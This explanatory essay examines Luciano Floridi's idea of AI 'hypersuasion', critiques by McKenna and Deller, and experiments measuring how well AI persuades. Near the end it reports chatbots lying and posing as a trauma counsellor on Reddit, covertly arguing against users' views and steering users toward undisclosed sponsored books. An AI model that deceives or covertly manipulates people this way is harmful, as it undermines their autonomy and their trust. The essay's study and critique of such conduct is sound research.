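# Hypersuasion: Luciano Floridi on AI's persuasive power

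## Floridi's argument that AI persuasion is new and dangerous

Hypersuasion is the personalised, constant and cheap influence that artificial intelligence (AI) can exert on what people believe, prefer and choose. Examples include a video feed that picks the next clip and a chatbot that argues for a candidate. Luciano Floridi, the philosopher who introduced the term, is the founding director of the Digital Ethics Center at Yale University, according to Public Seminar (2025). He thinks that "artificial intelligence" is a misnomer and that "artificial agency" would be more accurate. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes this claim as central to his account of what AI is.

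Floridi published "Hypersuasion – On AI's Persuasive Power and How to Deal with It" in May 2024 as an editor's letter in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. He returned to the idea that October in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Floridi, 2024), an essay introducing three special issues of the *American Philosophical Quarterly*. The essay separates old ethical problems that AI makes worse, such as bias and the loss of privacy, from three that he considers unprecedented: hypersuasion, the upheaval in copyright, and the flood of machine-made content. People have worried about propaganda, advertising and flattery since Plato, so Floridi needs to explain what has changed.

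### Persuasion and manipulation

Much of the argument depends on what kind of influence is meant. In *Sophistry on Steroids*, the philosopher Robin McKenna borrows a rough definition from communication research, in which persuasion is intentional influence over someone's attitudes or behaviour without coercion, force or manipulation. If a man turns against a tax only because he hears that his favourite commentator opposes it, the commentator has influenced him without persuading him.

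Rational persuasion is narrower. In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) give four conditions that are together sufficient for it. One person brings another to adopt an attitude; she does so only by giving reasons; he adopts the attitude because he recognises some of those reasons; and she intends all of this. A doctor who lays out the evidence on blood pressure and lets the patient weigh it meets the conditions. If she also shows him a frightening photograph to rush him, she no longer relies on reasons alone. Mitchell and Douglas argue that even rational persuasion can be wrong in some respect, though other considerations may outweigh the wrong, and that online platforms are especially likely to produce such cases.

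Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum wrote *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data for political campaigns. They define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. A shoe advert shown to a runner doesn't fit this definition, because it hardly exploits a weakness. A betting app does fit if it detects a losing streak and sends a bonus offer at that moment, without the gambler knowing why it arrived. Such practices can cost people money, but the three philosophers think the damage to autonomy goes deeper. Autonomy is a person's capacity to form beliefs and make choices that are their own. In a companion article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), they write that manipulation undermines autonomy by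 subverting the person's power to decide.

Floridi uses "manipulation" more loosely. In the October essay he describes AI systems suggesting the next film, a school, a job or a diet, and calls this shaping of preferences manipulation without asking whether it exploits a weakness. His usage is closer to everyday speech, in which influence is manipulative if it is either hidden or exploitative. This makes his thesis easier to satisfy than one built on the 2019 definition, and many readers would consider some of what he calls manipulation ordinary recommendation.

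### The steps of the argument

Floridi's reasoning in the May 2024 letter runs roughly as follows.

1. AI is a persuasive technology: people can use it to change what others think and do.
2. It is relentless, vast in scope, widely available, affordable and efficient at tailoring content to individuals, and those individuals spend more and more of their lives partly online.
3. So it outdoes earlier persuasive technologies, both in how deeply it can influence one person and in how many people it can reach.
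4. People will therefore use it to manipulate others, more often and with more success.
5. Such manipulation threatens autonomy.

The first step in the argument, that persuasive technology must always have some intention behind it, is the least controversial. *Behavior change beyond intervention*, an article on the design of health technology, attributes this view to the behaviour scientist B. J. Fogg, who gave the field of persuasive technology its vocabulary. The intention may come from the designer, the user's surroundings or the user, as when someone installs an app to make herself exercise. According to McKenna, Floridi treats AI in the same way. The advantage is that nobody has to decide whether a chatbot can intend anything, since the people who deploy it plainly can.

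The claim that AI persuasion is new rests on step 2. An assistant on a phone is available at any hour, unlike a human canvasser. Availability and affordability matter for persuaders because small groups can get the tool and each extra message costs almost nothing. Floridi attributes the tailoring to machine-generated content fitted to the individual user. The October essay adds that this tailoring can draw on personal data that was once held in separate places and can now be combined into a single profile, detailed enough to anticipate what the person will want. People also increasingly live what Floridi calls "onlife", online and offline at once, which gives AI more time to influence them.

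Earlier forms of persuasion had some of these features. Television reached a huge audience but showed the same advert to every household watching. A canvasser tailors each conversation well, but she tires and costs a day's wages. AI seems new in combining all these features.

In support of step 3, Floridi cites *Artificial Influence*, in which Burtell and Woodside (2023) considered what AI-driven persuasion might become. They wrote it when OpenAI's GPT-4 had just appeared, and they ran no experiment. They list several reasons why AI might out-persuade people. A system can produce many candidate replies and use the one it predicts will work best, like a politician with a room full of speechwriters. It has no reputation to protect and unlimited patience with difficult people. It can take on a role, such as that of a therapist, and benefit from the trust people place in that role. It can also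 follow up as often as is useful and adjust its message based on everyone else it has dealt with, whereas a doctor who wants a patient to exercise may not see him for months.

Burtell and Woodside thought these advantages would change politics by removing the middlemen. Campaigns now depend on volunteers and on people persuading their neighbours, which is slow. A campaign that could talk directly to millions of people, tailoring what it says to each of them, might shift mass opinion quickly.

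They also gave reasons for doubt. AI systems have no body, so they lack the gestures and mannerisms people use to judge whom to trust. They also have no first-hand experience, so a restaurant review means less coming from a system that cannot taste. Many people distrust new technology, or the companies and governments behind it. People often adopt the views of those around them, and nobody knew in 2023 whether this influence would carry over to a private chat with a machine. Some of this has dated, since chatbots now speak aloud and remember their users, but the point about first-hand experience still holds.

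The evidence on the other side was thin as well. To support the claim that persuasion works best when it is personal, Burtell and Woodside cited a consultancy's finding that 76% of shoppers felt frustrated when recommendations were not personalised. That finding is about what customers like, and is little evidence of whether a tailored argument changes anyone's mind about a tax. They also reported that users of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot popular in China, averaged 23 conversational turns per session, against nine between people texting each other. Those figures came from an in-house study and measure how long people keep chatting rather than what they come to believe.

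Step 3 was therefore a reasonable conjecture in 2024, but it contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. If a party's leaflets are no more convincing than last year's, but every voter now gets their own version at almost no cost, the reach of the influence has grown while its depth may not have changed. Floridi asserts that both grow, and McKenna calls his position alarmist mainly because of the claim about depth.

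Step 4 moves from what people can do with AI to what they will do. Floridi says without hedging that AI "can and will" serve to manipulate people's preferences, hopes and fears, "evermore commonly and successfully". "Commonly" is easy to defend. Burtell and Woodside put worldwide spending on advertising in 2021 at more than $700 billion, about 0.75% of the world's economic output, and an industry of that size will use a cheaper tool. "Successfully" is harder to defend, because only experiments, not a motive to manipulate, can show that the manipulation works.

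### Political harms, and the breadth of the definition

Floridi defines hypersuasion most fully in the October essay, as the pervasive ability to "limit and shape" people's capacity for free and independent decisions by subtly guiding their thoughts, beliefs, emotions and actions in directions that algorithms have set in advance. His example is the recommender system, the software that decides which posts, films or products a person sees. The May letter stresses machine-generated content tailored to its reader, which is what chatbots produce, so the two texts together cover systems that select content and systems that write it.

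Most of the political harms Floridi describes arise because AI systems select which news and viewpoints people see. This selective exposure puts people in echo chambers, where they hear their own opinions repeated, and reinforces their prejudices. Views polarise, and groups that disagree lose the ability to talk to each other. Floridi also thinks campaigns can influence elections through micro-targeting (sending different messages to small groups of voters based on their data) and deepfakes (realistic digital forgeries of images, voices or video). In his account, these harms fragment the public sphere and damage the integrity of democracy.

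He cites no studies for any of this in that part of the essay, which is a brief introduction. The harms also work in different ways. Micro-targeting depends on tailoring messages to their audience, whereas a single forged recording of a candidate can deceive a whole country. AI makes such forgery cheap and easy. Because deepfakes deceive through false evidence, people would have reason to fear them even if AI turned out to be no good at argument.

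Suppose a city is about to vote on a charge for driving into the centre, and a voter called Marta is undecided. For weeks she has watched short videos on the bus. She lingered over two clips about shopkeepers who fear losing customers, so the feed showed her more of them and almost nothing about air quality. The feed is relentless because it keeps selecting clips for her week after week, and it has scope because the same software selects clips for everyone else on the bus. It tailors what she sees only by choosing among videos that other people made. Her hours online provide both the data for this tailoring and the opportunity to influence her.

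No one has argued with her, and perhaps no one wanted her to vote against the charge. The company may only have wanted her to keep watching. By McKenna's definition, that is influence rather than persuasion, because the intention is missing. But Burtell and Woodside deliberately define AI persuasion so that it needs no intention. They mention a relevant concern, that a system rewarded for predicting clicks may do better if its users become more predictable, and that more extreme users may be easier to predict. Researchers at Berkeley had found such preference shifts in simulated users, though Burtell and Woodside thought it unclear whether the shifts happen in practice.

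On the evening before the vote, Marta asks a chatbot about the charge. A campaign against the charge has paid for the service and written the chatbot's instructions. (Burtell and Woodside imagined something similar, a virtual romantic partner that asks its user about a televised debate and then casts doubt on one of the candidates.) The chatbot asks what worries her. She mentions her mother, who drives in for hospital appointments, and it writes an argument about hospital appointments. She objects that there will be exemptions, and it answers that too. The chatbot is now tailoring the text itself, using what she has just said. Its availability matters because it is eleven at night, and its cost matters because no campaign could afford to send a well-briefed volunteer to every undecided voter for an hour.

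If the reasons are sound, Marta accepts them as reasons, and the campaign meant to convince her that way, the exchange could pass Mitchell and Douglas's test for rational persuasion. If the chatbot conceals who is paying and plays on her fear for her mother, the exchange looks much more like the manipulation that Susser and colleagues describe. The chat does give Marta one protection she lacked on the bus. She knows that she is discussing the charge and can ask for the other side, which is hard to do with a video feed.

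The example also shows that the concept of hypersuasion is ambiguous. The chatbot's conversation has the features described in the May letter, however fair its arguments are, because it is cheap to run, can continue indefinitely and is tailored to her. But it meets the October definition only if it limits her capacity to decide freely, and a good, honest argument may strengthen that capacity. Floridi tends to treat the features as if they entail a loss of autonomy. That is plausible for the feed, but for the chatbot it depends on what the chatbot says and what it hides.

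### Why Floridi calls the technology double-charged

Floridi calls AI persuasion technology "double-charged", meaning that forces pull it towards good and evil uses at the same time. He adds that the pull towards evil may be as strong as the pull towards good. He thinks it is a mistake to see the technology as a neutral instrument that is good or bad depending on who uses it.

Calling AI "double-charged" is different from calling it neutral, because something that carries two opposite charges, even equal ones, is not in the same condition as something that carries none. Health services that want people to take their medicine and betting companies that want people to keep playing are ready customers for a persuasive chatbot. Punishing misuse might be enough if AI were neutral, but if such pressures already act on it, societies have a reason to act before it is misused. Floridi calls for responsible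 design and legal oversight, as well as four safeguards in privacy, competition, accountability and education. The term "double-charged" does not commit him to the view that AI is bad on balance or that its evil uses will win.

When Floridi considers the idea that persuasive technology is neutral, he notes the erosion of autonomy as perhaps the only exception. He seems to mean that even good uses of the technology may erode people's autonomy. If a system uses hidden means to steer a smoker away from cigarettes, it is still steering him, just as a system that used the same means to sell him cigarettes would be.

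Floridi concedes that if some autonomy does erode, this may "arguably" be to the advantage of the persuaded individuals, their societies or the environment. He does not say that the advantage makes up for the loss, but the concession still fits awkwardly with the alarm in the rest of his argument. The problems also differ depending on who benefits. A smoker whom a program persuades to quit gains better health. If he installed the program himself, knowing how it works, it is doubtful that he has lost any autonomy, because he has used a tool to do what he had already decided to do. But if a household cuts its heating because an energy company's assistant has quietly played on its members' guilt, the climate and strangers benefit a little, while the members are colder because of a decision they did not really make.

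Susser and colleagues would object to the second case however much it helped the climate, because they regard respect for individual autonomy as a bedrock principle of liberal democracy. Floridi's position is more flexible, since it leaves more room to weigh autonomy against such benefits. But he then needs to explain who may do the weighing, and the companies and governments that deploy the technology are poorly placed to judge their own use of it.

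## Critics who locate the danger elsewhere

Roughly speaking, Robin McKenna, Floridi's main critic, distrusts the companies that run persuasive AI without thinking that their systems are unusually good at changing minds. McKenna (2026), in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, locates the danger in the huge amount of persuasive content that AI can produce at minimal cost, rather than in the power of any one message. McKenna had developed this view at greater length in *Sophistry on Steroids*, which presents it as a middle position between Floridi's alarm and the sceptical thought that AI adds little to existing tools of mass persuasion.

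Suppose a volunteer campaigning against the driving charge changes one mind in every fifty conversations, and a chatbot does equally well. If the campaign can afford 200 conversations with volunteers, it wins over four people. If it can afford 200,000 with the chatbot, it wins over 4,000, which might decide the vote even though the chatbot is no more persuasive than the volunteer.

### Why McKenna doubts that AI is hyper-persuasive

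The experiments available to McKenna mostly showed AI to be about as persuasive as people. Hui Bai and colleagues at Stanford found that messages from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, moved readers about as much as human-written ones on assault weapons, carbon taxes and parental leave. Researchers at Anthropic reported that larger models persuaded better and that its Claude 3 matched human writers in some contexts. A debate experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues was more favourable to Floridi. GPT-4 did no better than a human opponent when it knew nothing about the other person, but significantly better when it had a few facts, such as age, education and political affiliation.

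Matching humans at political persuasion would not make AI very persuasive, because humans are bad at it. Their attempts usually have small effects, campaigns often have no detectable effect, and persuasion is even harder in polarised countries. McKenna accepts that AI can change attitudes, but expects these changes to be small too.

McKenna attributes the difficulty to epistemic vigilance, people's tendency to check whether a source is reliable and well-meaning before believing it. The idea comes from Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues, who think evolution favoured vigilance because people who believed whatever others told them would have been easy to exploit. Vigilant people still make mistakes, but they are less gullible than those who worry about propaganda often assume. McKenna therefore suspects there may be a limit to how persuadable people are that even future models couldn't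 overcome.

This is the weakest part of the case because, even if there is a limit to persuasion, the argument doesn't establish where it lies. Much of the evidence for small effects comes from marketing, propaganda and campaign messages, which can't respond to people's doubts. A persuader that answers every doubt might have a considerably larger effect before reaching the limit.

Vigilance also may not work as well on chatbots as on people. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) hypothesises that the training that makes chatbots useful may also give them characteristics that get past the checks people evolved. However, in the debates reported in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026), people who knew or suspected that AI was involved were more critical of the arguments. The models still swayed participants and audiences, and a reader who thinks her neighbour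 wrote a post has no reason to suspect AI.

McKenna also takes Floridi to claim that AI will persuade significantly better than humans. But Floridi compares AI with earlier persuasive technologies, and a chatbot could be more persuasive than a leaflet without being more persuasive than a good canvasser. If it converses as well as a person, for about the price of a leaflet, Floridi's claim about depth could be true even though every study McKenna cites is right. Those studies do count against reading "hyper" as "superhuman", which Floridi's tone somewhat encourages.

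### Rationality, understanding and sophistry

McKenna sets aside deception and malicious users, because they would make the case against persuasive AI too easy, and asks what could be wrong with AI that offers genuine arguments for conclusions its owners endorse.

One answer, the rationality argument, is that beliefs acquired this way are irrational. McKenna rejects this because someone who discusses taxing the rich with a chatbot, hears several good arguments against it and becomes less confident has responded rationally to new evidence. People often can't check an argument's factual claims and have to judge the arguer instead, but McKenna sees no general reason to trust AI less than people, since AI invents facts and has biases but people also lie and get things wrong.

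A weaker version holds only that these beliefs are less rational than beliefs from some other source, so it depends on which source is meant. Hardly anyone can work through most issues alone, and McKenna thinks those who do gain understanding rather than rationality. A friend who knows a great deal about the fall of Gaddafi is a better guide to it than a language model, but an ignorant friend is worse, and few people have a well-informed friend for every subject.

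This seems right, but it mostly doesn't answer Floridi's complaint, which is about autonomy. A voter may respond rationally to each argument she sees while someone else chooses which ones she sees.

McKenna has mixed views on what *Sophistry on Steroids* calls the Millian argument. John Stuart Mill claimed in *On Liberty* that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that. Not everyone has to meet this standard, since most people can defer to someone who understands the issue. But if everyone gets their arguments and summaries from AI, there may eventually be nobody left to defer to, and people may lose the skill of building and testing arguments. McKenna finds this a bit alarmist because it leaves out the steps that would lead people to stop arguing or reading for themselves just because a machine can do it for them. But McKenna accepts that getting a summary of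 a vast body of information in minutes is a massive change, comparable to the arrival of writing, and that its effects are about as hard to predict at this early stage.

McKenna builds on the sophistry argument. The sophists were teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece who, by reputation, would argue either side for a fee. A language model will likewise argue against eating meat and then for it. *The sophist in the server*, an article on scientific judgment, makes the same comparison and describes language models as "generating reasons without belief". McKenna is concerned about how many of these artificial sophists a company can now deploy. McKenna doesn't think that having no stake in a conclusion is bad in itself, since people with a stake are the ones who have a motive to deceive.

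### The marketplace of arguments

Most disputed questions have good arguments on more than one side, and no one can think of them all. People therefore draw on a shared stock, which McKenna calls the marketplace of arguments. These arguments come from journalists, think tanks, universities and ordinary conversation. Ideally, the stock is a fair sample that includes the central arguments on every side and a proportionate share of the weaker ones.

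Real debates often fall short of this. But producing and publishing arguments takes time and labour, which has limited how far any one supplier could skew the stock of arguments. AI removes that limit, and only a handful of companies have the money, skills and infrastructure to build the leading models. McKenna fears that these companies could decide the balance of arguments on any issue they chose. The danger would remain even if the companies meant well, and it might remain even if the AI's arguments were of lower quality, because quantity can make up for that.

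Suppose there are ten decent arguments for the driving charge and ten against, and one company fills the local forums with polished versions of the ten against. Every post is true. Nobody manipulates Marta, and she weighs what she reads sensibly, but she meets nine arguments against the charge for every one in favour. It is unclear whether anyone has limited her freedom to decide, as Floridi's October definition requires. For McKenna, something has clearly gone wrong, because the company has damaged the stock of arguments that everyone in the city draws on.

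The argument's weak point is the step from who can build a model to who can use one. A campaign can rent a model without training it, and the low cost that Floridi stresses puts the tool within reach of small parties and residents' groups. If both sides run chatbots, their efforts may partly cancel out, and the available arguments may even improve. McKenna could reply that the companies still control the supply indirectly, because they set limits in training on which arguments their models will give. That is fair, but the danger is then a slight bias in everybody's arguments rather than a large volume of arguments from one owner.

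Arguments also have no effect unless people read them, however many are posted, and recommender systems determine much of what people see. McKenna's worry therefore depends on the power to present or withhold information selectively, which Floridi had already included in hypersuasion.

### How honest reasons can do harm

McKenna's worry would apply even if each act of persuasion were blameless. Mitchell and Douglas deny that persuasion is blameless just because it gives only reasons. In their view, a persuader who meets all four of their conditions can still interfere with someone's autonomy, lead her into a mistake, treat her as less than an equal, harm her, or speak up when it isn't the persuader's place.

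Mitchell and Douglas borrow an example from the philosopher Claudia Mills. A politician talks about jobs to conservative workers and about gay rights to a gay and lesbian group, and leaves out whatever would lose him votes with each. Mills finds this acceptable because nobody can cover every policy at every rally. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he chooses what to omit by its effect on votes, and so misleads both audiences and uses them as tools. Online, a persuader can also start with a message and find the people most susceptible to it.

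True statements can mislead too. In another of their cases, Daphne knows that a shop is unexpectedly closed but wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window gives the same hours, and that nobody has mentioned a closure. He forms a false belief from real evidence. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, describes a similar case, in which a historian states only the flattering facts about a favourite figure in a neutral tone. The historian may be persuading readers rationally but is still manipulating them.

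It may not take much evidence to keep people confused. Mitchell and Douglas cite an experiment on climate change by Sander van der Linden and colleagues. Some participants saw both the information that 97% of climate experts accept human-caused warming and a petition signed by 31,000 supposed scientists who doubted it. The two cancelled out, and participants' estimates of the scientific consensus did not change.

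All this helps Floridi more than it hurts him. He moves quickly from tailoring to a loss of autonomy, and Mitchell and Douglas explain how tailoring can wrong someone even when every word is true. But they don't claim that tailoring works especially well. In a study they cite of Facebook adverts before the 2018 midterm elections in Texas, the adverts changed overall turnout by just −0.04 percentage points, though adverts about abortion raised turnout among women in competitive districts by 1.86 points. Mitchell and Douglas warn against overstating such results. Their argument doesn't require large effects, because swaying a small share of an enormous audience still affects many people.

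In *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, Marin (2024) focuses on the setting in which persuasion happens. Someone looking for a healthier diet finds two camps online, each citing scientific studies about which blood fats matter. She can't judge whose evidence is stronger, so she may side with whichever camp reaches her first. That would count as rational persuasion under the four conditions, even though chance timing decided which side she took. Whoever controls the order in which arguments arrive therefore has an influence that nobody could detect by checking the messages one at a time.

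### When a convincing argument stops being evidence

Ari Deller, a philosopher at Cambridge, accepts the premise McKenna doubts about how strong AI's persuasive power is. In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, Deller (2026) expects AI to become far more persuasive than humans within the lifetimes of people now alive, without becoming reliably truthful. In McKenna's summary, developers can train for persuasiveness because people can tell when an argument has persuaded them, but people often can't tell whether its conclusion is true. AI's persuasiveness can therefore outpace its truthfulness even if nobody has bad motives.

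Deller thinks the main harm is what epistemologists call undercutting defeat. Someone who learns that her thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees loses her reason for thinking the room is 20 degrees, though she gains no evidence that it is at some other temperature. Deller thinks an abundance of highly persuasive AI arguments would similarly undermine people's reasons for the beliefs they form through argument.

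Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, makes this concrete:

odds after hearing a convincing argument = odds before × (chance of meeting such an argument if the claim is true ÷ chance of meeting one if it is false)

Suppose human debaters can find a convincing case for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A convincing case is then three times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, so it raises a claim that started at even odds to a probability of 75%. If an AI can find a convincing case for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, the ratio is about 1.06 and the same claim rises only to 51%. Readers who can't tell which arguments came from AI would have to discount honest human ones as well. Deller also expects such systems to intensify motivated reasoning. Anyone who wants a conclusion could ask an AI for a good case for it.

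McKenna agrees about these harms but thinks sheer volume is their more likely cause. The two explanations may be closer than they look. If each ordinary argument for a falsehood has an independent 5% chance of convincing a reader, then the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is about 92%. Real attempts aren't independent, and people get tired of hearing the same thing, so the true figure would be lower, but enough weak arguments can still be as persuasive as a strong one.

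Deller's paper also challenges McKenna's dismissal of the rationality argument. McKenna relied on there being no general reason to trust AI less than people, but a gap between AI's persuasiveness and its truthfulness would be one. Floridi mentions misinformation but bases his case on autonomy, and Deller's problem could arise even if nobody were steering anyone.

### What is really in dispute

Floridi and McKenna agree that quantity matters, since Floridi lists scope, availability and affordability among the things that make hypersuasion new. They disagree about how strong each message is and about who controls the technology. Floridi is worried partly because it is available to so many people, while McKenna is worried that few can make it.

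1. Does AI out-persuade people? If it only matches them, McKenna's diagnosis looks better, though Floridi can still fall back on the comparison with earlier technologies. If it does much better, human vigilance is a weaker protection than McKenna supposed, and Deller's first premise becomes easier to believe.

2. If AI does out-persuade people, is personalisation the cause? Floridi's account leans heavily on tailoring, and the debates with GPT-4 seemed to support him. But *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the published report of those debates, acknowledges a dispute over whether different groups really respond differently to the same message. If they mostly don't, a detailed personal profile gives a persuader little advantage.

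3. Does the effect appear in ordinary use? Participants in an experiment have agreed to read the message or talk to the chatbot. Elsewhere people scroll past, hear from the other side and forget. McKenna needs an answer as much as Floridi does, because a flood of arguments can't dominate public debate if hardly anyone pays attention to it.

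## What experiments show about AI's persuasive power

In 2025 the evidence mostly supported McKenna's view that AI persuades about as well as people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models with human persuaders. The average difference between the two was 0.02 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely attitudes vary across people), which could easily be due to chance.

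However, the results varied considerably between studies. Hölbling and colleagues suspected that the model, topic and format all mattered, but they had only twelve comparisons, too few to separate the effects. Seven of the twelve used a single written message rather than a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old, so the finding of rough parity largely reflects weak models writing single messages.

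### Debaters, canvassers and donations

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against much stronger opponents. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, which let the team subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

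| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Even so, the team estimated that none of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

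A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that gifts of fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. That seems right, because it is easy to give away a few pence one has just received, and the AI's threefold advantage might not hold if people were asked for £20 a month.

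Still, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reported sizeable effects on both attitudes and actions. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier evidence, however, that the fact-heavy conversations that best change attitudes are less effective at prompting political action. For the donation test, they told the AI to focus on what each gift would achieve.

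The text format probably helped the AI, because people can't see a human canvasser in a text chat either. Burtell and Woodside had expected AI to be less persuasive because it has no body. The humans were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. A friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than either the strangers or the AI.

Floridi compares AI with earlier persuasive technologies, which are easier to beat than debaters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), with 19,145 participants, found that chatbots outdid standard campaign adverts. In one of its experiments, the human advocate appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds, while the chat could last 500 seconds. Some of the chatbot's advantage may come from this extra time, and a campaign would have to get voters to stay that long without paying them.

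Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. The remaining 1.9 points matter despite their size because they suggest that some participants really changed their minds. People who had only been humouring the researchers would have had little reason to keep it up for months.

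So McKenna's doubt about depth no longer holds for text conversations that people agree to have. But AI is still far from irresistible. AI's lead over good human persuaders is a few points on a 100-point scale, and it shrinks to 1.5 points within a year.

### Personal details and the number of claims

The best early support for Floridi's emphasis on tailoring came from Salvi's study of debates with GPT-4. But Hölbling and colleagues list just 300 participants for each of the study's two comparisons between GPT-4 and humans, one with personal details and one without.

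Hackenburg had already led a much larger test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which used 19 models and more than 42,000 people in the UK. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, summarises the results in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). Further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Models that put more facts in their answers persuaded better, while fitting the answers to people's attitudes and demographics did little. Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found that micro-targeted messages did little better than one generic message.

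A chatbot can also tailor its replies without a profile, by responding to what the person has just said. In the *Levers* experiments, a conversation was more persuasive than a static message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. This gives some support to the idea that tailoring replies in this way helps persuade people. But a conversation also has room for more facts, and Argyle and colleagues found little benefit from interaction, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage comes from tailoring.

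The 2026 experiments suggest that the AI's advantage comes from how much it says. Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which showed them how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have said in their place. The coached debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second. When the team limited it to about 55 words per reply with a delay of 92 seconds, roughly the debaters' own pace, it tied exactly with the coached debaters.

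The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims closely predicted persuasive effect, and after adjusting for that number, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and humans. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show that the claims themselves caused the effect, but the two findings fit together well.

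More claims might persuade in several ways, and the data don't show which ones matter. Each claim may add a little. A long list may look like a strong case, so that people respond partly to its length, which falls short of rational persuasion. Or a long list may be more likely to include the one point that a particular person cares about. This last possibility is a problem for Floridi's emphasis on tailoring, because a chatbot that makes 37 claims about the driving charge may well mention hospital appointments without having any information about Marta's mother.

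McKenna expected the number of arguments in circulation to matter across a whole society. The number of arguments also seems to matter within a single conversation, so the contrast between strong messages and numerous ones may be less sharp than McKenna suggested. Personal data might still help in ways that these experiments didn't test. The experiments used demographic details and stated attitudes, whereas Floridi imagines a profile combining years of records from many sources.

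### Persuasion that people did not ask for

Researchers usually pay participants to sit through the persuasion, which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) call "enforced exposure" in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied conditions much closer to ordinary use. He randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

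The eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

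This is strong evidence against Floridi, because the stealthy chatbot comes close to his October definition. It subtly guides people, during everyday use, in a direction someone else has set. The small effect has at least two possible explanations: the policy may have seldom come up, or an argument slipped into a reply about something else may be weak. If the policy seldom came up, a company could make its chatbot raise the subject more often, but users would then be more likely to notice.

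Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. David Rand, who has run persuasion experiments on voters, calls getting people to engage with a bot at all "a high bar to clear" (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects in the 2026 American midterm elections and found none. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 out of every 100,000 voters texted.

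The rest of Tadepalli's case is weaker. Tadepalli notes that Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated adverts, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But polls miss for many reasons, and an error of four points could easily mask a real effect of one point. The failure of AI-generated adverts is also weak evidence of how well AI persuades in conversation. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of impact. That report is from 2024, before most of the models that beat the debaters existed.

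AI has been persuasive in some real settings. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users by how often they changed minds. They also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a fifth of the books were sponsored. People using the chatbot picked sponsored books nearly three times as often as those using the search engine.

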